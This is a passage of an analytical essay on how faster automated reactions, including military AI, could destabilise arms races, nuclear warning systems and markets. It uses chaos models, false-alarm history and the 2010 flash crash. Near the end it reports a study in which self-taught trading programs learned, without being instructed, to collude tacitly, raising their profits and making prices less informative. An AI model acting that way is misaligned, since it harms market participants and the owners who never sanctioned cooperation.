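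A government cannot easily tell how near the threshold is, because a scare that fades shows no obvious sign of how close it came. One clue is how long the scare takes to fade. In the example, a disturbance of 1 falls below 0.7 after one reaction, while a disturbance of 1.9 takes six. If scares between two states last longer and longer, the states may be getting closer to the threshold, even if every scare so far has ended peacefully.

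### Chaos in models of arms races

Tiny differences matter only near the threshold of an S-shaped curve, but almost everywhere in a chaotic system. In mathematics, a chaotic system follows rules that fix each step exactly, without randomness, but paths from two nearly identical starting points separate so quickly that nobody can predict where the system will be after a while.

Alvin Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University, applied this idea to war in the journal Nature in 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *Can You Calculate the Unpredictable?* quotes his description of war as a "breakdown in predictability", in which a radar malfunction or a disobeyed order can lead to large, unforeseen changes. This is very close to Mallery's small disturbance. Saperstein based his model on an equation called the logistic map. If x is the proportion of its resources that one country spends on defence,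 between 0 and 1, its rival's next figure is

y = 4βx(1 − x),

where β is how strongly the rival reacts. The first country then responds to y in the same way.

Faber and Koppelaar (1995), in *Chaos Theory and Social Science*, describe what happens as β rises. Up to 0.75, spending settles at a steady level. From there to about 0.86, it alternates between two levels, then among more and more of them, and above about 0.89 it is chaotic. If one arms race starts at 0.300 and another at 0.301, both end up at 0.64 when β is 0.7, but when β is 1 they are at about 0.04 and 0.62 after ten reactions.

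However, the factor (1 − x) introduces the strange assumption that the rival spends most when x is one half and less as x rises further, so a country facing an enemy that put everything into weapons would spend nothing. Chaos in this model depends on that downturn. If higher spending always brought a larger response, as in a reinforcing loop, the two countries might race to the limit or settle down, but they would not behave chaotically. The model is therefore a poor match for Mallery's argument about escalation.

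Chaotic military spending varies unpredictably between limits, but something else has to explain why this leads to fighting. In *Chaos and Determinism* (1986), Saperstein postulated that war corresponds to chaos and peace to predictable behaviour. In *Chaos As A Tool for Exploring Questions of International Security* (1994), he was still using chaos to think about crisis instability rather than to forecast particular wars.

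Two other models appeared around the time of Mallery's conference paper. Grossmann and Mayer-Kress (1989), in *Chaos in the international arms race*, refined Saperstein's variables. In their simulations, spending changed from stable to chaotic more sharply and at weaker reactions. Saperstein and Mayer-Kress (1988), in *A Nonlinear Dynamical Model of the Impact of SDI*, simulated the missile defence programme that Mallery also wrote about. They tracked each superpower's missiles, missile defences, and weapons for attacking those defences, and varied the rates of build-up at random to represent unpredictable human decisions. Under most assumptions, missile defence prolonged the race in offensive weapons. When they accelerated the build-up strongly, the results became unstable, which they interpreted as a transition to chaos.

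Of these results, the effect of a faster build-up comes closest to Mallery's claim about speed. But the simulation moves in fixed steps, so a faster build-up adds more weapons per step without shortening the wait between steps. This resembles the earlier example of the government that cut its patrols too much based on day-old reports. The simulation does not show what would happen if AI also shortened the wait.

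The chaos models rest on very little data. Saperstein told the Los Angeles Times that the data were hard to get and interpret. According to Faber and Koppelaar, he was the only one of these modellers to test his equations against real figures. He used spending in the mid-1930s by France, Britain and the Soviet Union on one side and Germany and Italy on the other, and estimated 12 equations from two observations each. Ten were in the stable range, but the Soviet response to Germany came out as chaotic and the response to Italy alternated between two levels. Faber and Koppelaar thought the estimates almost worthless, because two observations cannot show whether an equation fits. They also objected that Saperstein had not compared arms races that led to war with those that did not.

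At the time, researchers still disagreed about whether arms races make war more likely. Rider, Findley and Diehl partly answered the question in 2011, when they found that arms races between long-standing rivals are associated with a much higher probability of war (cited in Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*). Their evidence is about arms races in general, and chaotic arms races remain a mathematical possibility. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) still lists chaos among the ways that AI systems which adapt to one another could become unstable, alongside feedback loops and sudden changes in how a whole system behaves.

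### A 2026 model of escalation

Kempkey and colleagues take a different approach, with no feedback equations. They ask how smaller conflicts, such as civil wars and proxy wars, might lead to war between great powers, and break the process into stages:

1. A smaller conflict occurs.
2. Great powers become involved on opposite sides.
3. Their involvement escalates towards direct fighting.
4. Attempts to de-escalate fail.

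The risk of a great-power war is the rate of such conflicts multiplied by the probability of each later stage. A second formula, for indirect effects, multiplies together the usual rate of great-power crises, the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and a factor for how much smaller conflicts unsettle the whole system.

Both formulas include AI speed as "decision-making timeline compression", meaning shorter decision time. In the first formula, it raises the probability of escalation. In the second, it raises the probability that a crisis becomes a war. Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the size of either increase. They apply British intelligence analysts' terms for probability, such as "likely", only to the direction of each change, so a "likely" rise in escalation could still be tiny. For proxy wars, they think the overall increase in risk may be small, partly because AI could also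 improve early warning and crisis management.

The first formula separates escalation from de-escalation, which roughly captures the balance between reactions and restraint. Both were strong in the Cuban Missile Crisis. But the paper lists shorter decision time only under escalation and attributes weaker de-escalation mainly to disinformation. If faster reactions also leave less time for diplomacy, they should count under both. If they raised both the chance of escalation and the chance that de-escalation fails by half, the risk would be 2.25 times as high. The formula would still leave out the repeated exchanges that make speed dangerous in the compounding example, because each stage happens only once.

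Their figures come from history before military AI. The Cold War had dozens of proxy conflicts, and none became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the pressure to escalate was high and that people managed it, partly because they had hours to decide. But the same record would also be consistent with low pressure. As evidence that the pressure was high, they cite Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. In 41.4 per cent of them, the adversary escalated anyway. That figure is weak evidence of how likely great powers are to fight each other, because an adversary can attack an ally without the ally's protector joining in.

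Their other evidence is about false alarms. American warning centres held more than 20,000 first-stage conferences about possible missile attacks between 1977 and the mid-1980s, and 1,152 of these went on to a second stage, nearly three a week. Disturbances were therefore common, and the first check stopped at least 94 per cent of them. The figures do not show what the others would have led to if nobody had checked.

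Kempkey and colleagues take the frequency of crises from the International Crisis Behavior project, a database of 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, or about five a year. That rate is too high for crises between great powers alone, because the database includes most of the world's states. It also doesn't measure how often small disturbances grow, because the database includes only events that had already become crises. To measure that, a researcher would need to count the border clashes and misread military exercises that didn't become crises, and know how quickly each side reacted.

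## What shorter decision time does to false alarms and first strikes

Most border clashes and misread exercises go unrecorded unless they turn into crises, but missile-warning centres have kept count of their scares. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports that officers at the American centres held 78 conferences in 1979 to judge signals that might have meant an attack on North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980.

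Each time a signal appeared, the officers had to find out what it was before the president lost the chance to respond, which would happen once incoming warheads could destroy the missiles or the command posts. If AI shortens that decision time, more alarms will still be unexplained when it runs out, unless AI also helps officers explain them sooner.

### The race between checking and the deadline

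Suppose officers are equally likely to settle an alarm in any given minute, however long they have already spent on it. If they need m minutes on average, they settle a fraction dt/m of the open alarms in a short interval dt. The share still open, S, therefore follows dS/dt = −S/m. It starts at one, and by a deadline D minutes away it has fallen to

e^(−D/m).

The table applies this to an imaginary warning centre with 50 alarms a year.

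| Deadline | Average time to resolve | Share unresolved | Unresolved alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 3.6% | About 2 |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 19% | About 9 |
| 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 3.6% | About 2 |
| 10 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 0.13% | One in 16 years |

In this example, halving the deadline leaves five times as many alarms unresolved. In general, the new unresolved share is the square root of the old one, so the relative increase is largest for the safest systems. A system that left one alarm in 10,000 unresolved would now leave one in 100. But only the ratio of D to m matters, so officers who work twice as fast would exactly offset the halved deadline.

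Software cannot shorten all of the checking. Hart and Goldwater explain that satellites should detect a missile's heat shortly after launch, while the early-warning radars would pick up an intercontinental missile several minutes later. Until then, an empty radar screen does not show that the alarm is false. Suppose the average of three minutes consists of a fixed two-minute wait for the radar and about one minute of analysis. With a five-minute deadline, 5 per cent of alarms would be unresolved when time ran out, and software that halved the analysis time would cut this to 0.25 per cent. With a two-minute deadline, even the best software would leave every alarm unresolved, because the wait for the radar would take up all the available time.

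An unresolved alarm doesn't have to lead to a launch, because a leader can still wait to see whether anything explodes. The formula gives the number of times leaders would have to choose without knowing whether the alarm is real, but it doesn't predict their choices.

### How officers resolved the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on the live display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation to President Carter, relayed in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), officers at two other command centres noticed discrepancies within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. A conference conclusively judged the attack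 false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* puts the time at three minutes.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces an account by Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, of a false alarm that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had described to him. Brzezinski understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. His military assistant called to report about 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, a third call informed him that other warning systems showed no launches. A check lasting almost six minutes is quick, but it would have used up most of a seven-minute deadline and missed a three-minute one.

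In the next major false alarm, forces reacted before anyone had finished checking the warning. Early on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, the headquarters for American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later, it showed more. A faulty chip was replacing some of the zeros in NORAD's routine messages with twos. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post recognised within minutes that the data was false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

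The duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, so their crews started the engines. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Strategic Air Command then told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data taken directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. This added a short delay to strengthen restraint.

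The third alarm was Soviet. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported one missile launch, and then several more. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, an article about research at RAND, Petrov first reported the alarm as false on instinct, because he knew the system had glitches. He repeated the report after technicians told him they could not find the missiles by radar or telescope. He also doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellite had mistaken sunlight on cloud tops for launches. The article does not give the time he took, but he made his first report before he had the technicians' evidence.

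In all three cases, people compared the warning with other evidence. They might have read that evidence differently during a confrontation like the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have launched bombers or done worse if there had been serious political tension or a Soviet missile test at the same time.

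### Estimates of the risk in a crisis

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) modelled the steps from an alarm to a launch. It concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted "launch on warning", which means firing on sensor evidence before any warhead lands. Under that policy, it estimated that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of including a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

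In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the risk per year instead. They adapted their model of warning times from Wallace and colleagues and from Marsh's 1985 master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. The model uses the exponential formula above, with American alarm counts from 1977 to 1983, which ranged from 43 to 255 a year. The most likely value for the average time to resolve an alarm is 3.5 minutes. The deadline depends on where the missile seems to come from and on whether satellites and radars must both detect it.

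| Apparent attack | Deadline if both must detect it | Deadline if either is enough | Unresolved if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the United States, from land | 15.25 minutes | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| On Russia, from land | 11 minutes | 16 minutes | 1% |
| On the United States, from a submarine | About zero | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| On Russia, from a submarine | About zero | About zero | Nearly all |

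The deadlines are the most likely values from *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). The last column is calculated from the formula with an average of 3.5 minutes. Against a land-based attack, a government gains about five minutes by acting on one kind of sensor instead of waiting for both. Barrett and colleagues assume that the two countries wait for both kinds in calm periods but not in a crisis. Under that assumption, a tight deadline would lead governments to accept weaker evidence when relations are at their worst.

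International tension can also count as evidence of an attack. The appendix quotes Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the likelihood of an attack. Any two were enough for a high-confidence warning, so if a crisis was bad enough for intelligence to count as one, a single false signal from a satellite or radar could supply the other. NORAD might even treat a broken sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs could have disabled it.

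This rule is reasonable. Suppose a signal is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at any other time. If officials had put the chance of an attack at one in a million, the signal should raise their estimate to about one in 1,000. If they had put it at one in 100, their new estimate should be 91 per cent. Earlier alerts and threats therefore make the next false alarm more convincing, even to officials who reason perfectly.

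A crisis also lasts long enough to include many alarms. American forces spent 30 days on heightened alert in 1962, and at the 1977 to 1983 average of about 143 alarms a year, a period that long would include about 12. The chance that at least one was still unresolved at the deadline would be about 4 per cent if they all looked like land-based attacks on the United States and 99 per cent if they all looked like submarine attacks, with officers checking equally quickly in both cases.

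Barrett and colleagues estimate that the yearly probability of either country launching because of a false alarm is 2 per cent on average, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. These figures are compatible with the 50 per cent from Wallace and colleagues, which applies only during a lengthy crisis. For example, if there is a 2 per cent yearly chance of a crisis, a 50 per cent chance of a serious alarm during it and a 50 per cent chance that leaders then launch, the yearly chance of a launch is 0.5 per cent.

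The model's estimate of the chance that leaders launch is close to a guess. No historical case seemed applicable, so the model treats every value from zero to one as equally likely. It is a better test of the effect of extra time. If both countries kept their submarines so far away that their missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, or from 0.3 to 0.03 per cent if the danger exists only during crises. This is the clearest quantitative support for the idea that decision time matters, although it follows from the model's assumptions, not from observation.

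The model also treats the chance of a crisis as a fixed input, so an alarm cannot start a crisis or make one worse. After the false alarms of 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an official would not assure them that this could not happen, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

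### Whether AI adds time or takes it away

Michael Wallace himself said in a 1986 interview with Peace Magazine that it hardly mattered whether leaders had one minute, five or ten, because people under such pressure follow standard procedures and do no better than a computer. If he was right, the smooth curve in the formula is misleading, and only a delay long enough for careful thought makes a difference. During the 1979 alarm, however, officers found serious inconsistencies within a minute, which suggests that even a short delay can help. But they were checking a display, which takes less thought than deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

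People who expect AI to add time are usually thinking of this kind of checking. Hersman, Younis and colleagues write that for most of the nuclear age, the prevailing view was that better warning gives leaders more time to decide and reduces the pressure to use their weapons before losing them. According to the World Economic Forum article, some experts at RAND's workshops hoped that a reliable AI could one day save people from mistakes made under pressure. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 support the idea that AI could add time, because the evidence that exposed each error was already in the warning system, and a program could have compared the displays almost at once.

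Those who expect AI to shorten decision time are thinking mainly about attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, explains that militaries want AI partly to operate at "machine speed" and act before an opponent has finished deciding. He also describes how drones and pattern-recognition software could track mobile missile launchers and submarines. A government that fears losing those forces has less reason to think it can safely wait.

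Both positions can be right, because they concern different parts of the ratio D/m. A government's own software can shorten m, the time it needs to check an alarm, while its rival's software can shorten D, the time it has. No government controls both, and one that buys faster weapons to protect itself shortens the other side's deadline. If D and m both halve, as in the third row of the first table, the number of unresolved alarms does not change. But the wait for radar evidence is fixed, and a military that tries to act before its opponent can decide is trying to worsen the opponent's ratio.

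A government may also choose not to use the time that AI saves to check alarms. The Jamestown Foundation expects China to deal with false alarms through technology rather than through political or regulatory safeguards that could slow its counterstrike. It reports optimism in China that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, and interest in fusing data from different kinds of sensors. It warns that both could undermine the practice of requiring two independent kinds of evidence. An officer who saw only a program's combined result could not make the comparison that exposed the error in 1979.

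### The premium on haste

Fear of an attack can also create a deadline when there has been no alarm. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

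Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses 100 if its rival strikes first, 80 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither strikes. If it puts the chance of an imminent attack at p, its average loss from waiting is 100p, so striking first is the smaller loss only if p is above 80 per cent. Now suppose better surveillance and faster weapons would let it destroy most of its rival's forces before the rival could use them, reducing its loss from striking first to 30. Striking first would then be the smaller loss whenever p is above 30 per cent.

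Each country's fear can also increase the other's in a feedback loop. Suppose each starts by putting the chance that the other will attack at 5 per cent, and a misread exercise raises one country's estimate by 10 points. It takes precautions, which raise its rival's estimate by 8 points, and the rival's own precautions then raise the first country's estimate by another 6.4. Each country's estimate rises by 0.8 points for every point the other's rises, so the gain around the whole loop is 0.64 and the increases die away, as in Richardson's stable case. The first country's estimate still ends up at about 33 per cent, well below the old threshold of 80 but just above the new one of 30. The two countries have therefore lost crisis stability, and could go to war although neither wanted to and nothing malfunctioned.

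In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling called the advantage of striking first, or of being quick to strike back, a premium on haste. He thought it was about the worst mischief anyone could introduce into military forces. In the example, this premium lowers the threshold from 80 to 30. Faster weapons that cannot disarm the other side do not change the threshold. But military planners have often aimed to disarm the enemy quickly. American planners classed Soviet and Chinese command centres, missile bases and air bases as "time urgent" targets, according to the National Security Archive (2019). A frightened government has the most reason to use these forces early.

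Horowitz applied this kind of reasoning to AI in "When Speed Kills" (2019), an article about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. He considered how these weapons might affect deterrence by speeding up operations and reducing human control, when their capabilities were still uncertain. Uncertainty matters because a government can count its rival's missiles from satellite photographs but cannot see how good the rival's software is. It might prepare for a faster opponent than it faces, and its preparations would look just as threatening as if its estimate were correct.

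His later article extends the argument to nuclear weapons. A government might fear losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders would have no time to make a reasoned decision about using nuclear weapons. It could then adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to launch. Edward Geist of RAND similarly told the World Economic Forum that people who think they will lose if they hesitate could have "itchier trigger fingers", even with humans still nominally in control.

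Even without AI, the Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it developed a system called Perimeter. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to Soviet missiles. Horowitz notes that accounts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

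Delegating retaliation in this way could also reduce haste, because leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This benefit depends on the system waiting for actual explosions, since a system that fired on a warning would leave no time to check whether the warning was real.

Horowitz also gives reasons to think that militaries will be cautious: they test their systems, they want them to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He expects governments to take fewer risks with AI in nuclear forces the more confident they are that those forces would survive a first strike. A government without that confidence might automate even if it trusted its officers' judgement more than the software's, because the officers' order might come too late.

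## How programs that each work correctly can destabilise a system together

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers had new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen followed the two sellers' prices and worked out the rules behind them.

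Once a day, a program run by the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of these two numbers, called the loop gain, is about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27 per cent a day and doubled about every three days.

Eisen's figures fit this rule closely. Starting from $1,730,045.91, two full rounds and one more increase by bordeebook give a price within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 he saw at the end of the next day, though that is one round more than a strictly daily pattern allows. Eight further rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97, and Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed.

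Both programs did what their owners had set them to do. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and was relying on its better reviews to attract a customer. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would have had to buy profnath's copy to resell, so it needed a higher price. If either seller had kept its price fixed, the other's program would have adjusted once and stopped.

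Each program was stable by itself and would have been harmless with a different partner. Two sellers using profnath's rule would have cut their prices by about a third of one per cent per round. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25 per cent and bordeebook had kept the same markup, the loop gain would have been about 0.95 and both prices would have fallen. The sellers could not have found the problem by testing their own programs against a fixed price, because it depended on the product of the two programs' multipliers.

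A maximum price of, say, $500 would not have changed the loop gain. Both prices would still have climbed to the maximum and stayed near it. Eisen noted that neither program had a "sanity check", and a program that can charge millions for a textbook is arguably badly designed, but that flaw did not cause the prices to climb.

This loop was also very slow. If the climb began at around $106, it took about 51 rounds to reach the peak, or seven weeks at one round a day. That gave the sellers plenty of time to step in, but it did not help while nobody was checking the price.

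### Trading programs that follow a trend

Mallery saw the same problem in 1980s trading programs that reacted to how fast a price was moving. Each program traded for its owner's profit "without regard for collective consequences" and strengthened the trend it was following.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that whenever a share rises by a dollar, one such program buys enough to push it up by another 15 cents. The program then reacts to those 15 cents, and so on. One program alone turns a one-dollar rise into a total rise of 1/(1 − 0.15), or about $1.18. Five identical programs add 75 cents for each dollar, so the total rise becomes four dollars. Seven add $1.05 for each dollar, so each rise is larger than the one before. The market becomes unstable when the seventh program joins, even though that program is identical to the first and would pass the same tests.

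Mallery thought that an experienced trader would recognise when a price had gone too far. The programs could not, because they had no way to detect that conditions had moved outside the range their rules covered. He expected smarter programs to exploit this by starting a false trend, waiting for the simpler programs to follow it, and profiting from the swing. Something similar happened later. In 2016, the London trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to "spoofing", the practice of placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders.

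Mallery presented his paper about five months after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 per cent in a day. His discussion of volatile markets does not name the crash, but the official inquiries dealt with the kind of trading he had in mind. The Brady Commission, which President Reagan appointed, put much of the blame on "portfolio insurance", in which institutions used formulas to sell more as prices fell and so limit their losses. One institution could do this safely, but when many did it together, their sales lowered prices and so triggered further sales. Other traders could predict those sales and sold first, which resembles the counterplanning that Mallery described.

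Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of share trading, also found that program trading had made the fall faster and deeper, but did not conclude that it was the only cause. The economist Richard Roll noted that share prices fell steeply around the world that month, including in countries with little computerised trading. Program trading may therefore explain part of the American crash, but probably not why it happened at all.

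### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Investigators had much better records of the next famous case. American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and recovered almost as quickly. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades electronically in Chicago. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the sequence in CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010):

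1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. News of the European debt crisis had already unsettled the market, and offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk by more than half since the morning. The program's target was to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
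2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. Volume had risen, so the fund's program sold faster, and the price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.
3. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders mostly bought from and sold to each other. They traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The price fell by another 1.7 per cent.
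4. At 2:45:28, the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared.
5. Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and soon began to recover, although the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51.

The fund's rule created a loop because its sales added to the trading volume that determined how much it sold next. If each contract it sold led to k contracts of trading within a minute, including the original sale, the fund would sell another 0.09k contracts in the next minute. If each contract changed hands two or three times, each round of sales would be much smaller than the last. If k were above about 11, the fund's sales would keep accelerating without any outside cause. Nobody has measured k for that afternoon, but in those 14 seconds the high-frequency traders exchanged about 135 contracts for every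 one they kept. Volume is normally a reasonable guide to the number of buyers, but here it rose because traders kept reselling the same contracts.

The high-frequency firms' programs do not seem to have malfunctioned either. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. It classified the 16 most active accounts that held only small positions as high-frequency traders, and less active accounts with similar habits as market makers. It then measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, but the high-frequency traders' pattern while the price was falling was not significantly different from their pattern on the three calmer days.

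Their usual behaviour was a problem under unusual selling pressure. On ordinary days, these accounts made about 34 per cent of the purchases that accept a seller's price immediately, but about 58 per cent of those made just before the price rose. They sold in the same way. They could act on a signal before slower traders had updated their offers. They also kept their holdings small, never above about 4,000 contracts, which is prudent for any one firm. But longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors wanted to buy, and all the high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000. In the 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders had contributed to the crash but had not caused it.

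Researchers still disagree about the fund's role. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never placed orders that would have been filled immediately at the going price. Menkveld and Yueshen examined its trades and found that half of its orders were of this kind. They suspected that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index had broken down. Another team found abnormal trading in the hours before the sale began. American prosecutors and the CFTC later accused Sarao of adding to the imbalance that day. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit".

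The regulators' staffs did criticise one part of the program's design, which let it sell so much without taking the price into account. Like the missing price limit on the textbook, this was a weakness in a program that otherwise followed its instructions. When the same fund company had sold a similar number of contracts before, using people as well as programs that considered price and time, the first 75,000 took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes in 2010.

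A second crisis followed in individual shares, where the safeguards themselves did harm. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after a sudden price movement so that staff could check for faulty data and decide whether it was safe to continue. Each pause was reasonable, but these firms supplied many of the offers to buy, and when they withdrew at the same time, some sellers had almost no buyers. Their orders were matched with "stub quotes", token offers that firms had placed far from the market price to meet a formal requirement. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The five-second pause in Chicago could not prevent this because it covered only the futures contract.

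### Measuring how much trading causes more trading

Two physicists turned economists, Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette, tried to measure a market's loop gain directly. They used a model called a Hawkes process, which engineers and scientists also apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, the expected rate of price changes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σφ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the rate at which outside news causes price changes. Each earlier change, at time tᵢ, raises the rate by φ, which fades over time. The total area under φ, written n, is the average number of further changes that one change directly causes. As with the chains of border incidents earlier, if n is below one, each change caused by news leads on average to 1/(1 − n) changes in total, including itself. News directly causes a share 1 − n of all changes, and earlier changes cause the rest.

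Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to the E-mini from 1998 to 2010. The share of price changes they traced to outside information fell from 70 per cent in 1998 to less than 30 per cent from 2007, so n rose from 0.3 to more than 0.7. Each piece of news caused about 1.4 price changes in 1998 and more than 3.3 from 2007. Automated trading spread during the same years, so the rise in n looks like good evidence for Mallery's claim that faster reactions raise the gain.

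But the result depends on how long a price change is assumed to go on causing others. Filimonov and Sornette used a φ that fades exponentially, which gives little weight to late effects. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud used one that fades much more slowly, in line with other evidence that busy periods in markets have lasting effects. They found that n had stayed close to one throughout the decade and had not risen, according to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015).

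Both results can come from the same market, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 1998 each price change caused an average of 0.5 more within a minute and another 0.4 over the next few hours, so n was 0.9. By 2010, faster programs had brought some of the later reactions into the first minute, so each change caused 0.7 within a minute and 0.2 afterwards. A method that detects only the quick reactions would mistake the slower ones for responses to news. It would put n at 0.5 in 1998 and 0.7 in 2010, although the total had stayed at 0.9. Hardiman and colleagues agreed that short-term feedback had increased, and disputed only the rise in the total.

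If they are right, this market became much faster without any increase in its gain, as happens with a shorter lag in Richardson's equations. Mallery's step would then fail in the system he used as his example. Speed could still do harm, because although a disturbance fades with n at 0.9, people have less time to deal with it before it fades if most of the reactions come within a minute.

The 2015 review reports that a second method, which needs no assumption about the shape of φ, also put n close to one, as Hardiman and colleagues' first method had. If price changes were independent of each other, the variance of the number of changes in a given period would equal the average number. When changes cause other changes, they come in bursts, and over long periods the variance approaches the average multiplied by 1/(1 − n)². A variance 100 times the average would therefore imply that n is 0.9.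 The result is not conclusive, because news can also arrive in bursts, which would raise the variance even if traders ignored each other.

Because n counts upward and downward price changes alike, even a correct value would not predict crashes. A market with a high n could have many price changes but little overall movement in prices. But it would be sensitive to small changes in behaviour. If n rose from 0.98 to 0.99, each piece of news would cause 100 price changes on average instead of 50.

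The programs in all these studies followed rules that people had written, but more recent research looks at programs that learn how to trade. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji put self-taught trading programs into a simulated market. The programs learned to hold back from competing with each other, which increased their profits and made prices less informative, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. This outcome also came from how the programs interacted, but it does not support Mallery's fear of amplification, because the programs showed too much restraint rather than setting off a runaway reaction.

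### From markets to states

Mallery pointed out that rival states have no clear equivalent of the price that limits a swing in a market. When a share becomes cheap enough, some investors buy it because they expect a profit, and their purchases hold the price up without anyone having to organise them. A government that thinks a crisis has gone too far cannot calm it by placing a profitable bet that it will ease.

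However, price is a weaker brake than Mallery implied. The textbook sellers' programs ignored whether anyone was buying, so even a price of $23 million did not stop them. In 2010, the investors who might have bought cheap futures were too slow or too worried to do so during the worst seconds. CFTC and SEC staff suggested that prices may have been moving too fast for them. Price seems to have restrained the market only over minutes, so the exchange had to intervene during those seconds.

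For states, the danger of war is a partial equivalent to price. As a crisis gets worse, each further step risks more, and a government that would accept a clash over a border post may refuse to risk a city. But while a cheaper share is more attractive to anyone who believes in its value, a greater danger of war can make a government either hold back or strike first. Software will also ignore the danger if its designers leave it out, as the fund's program ignored the price.

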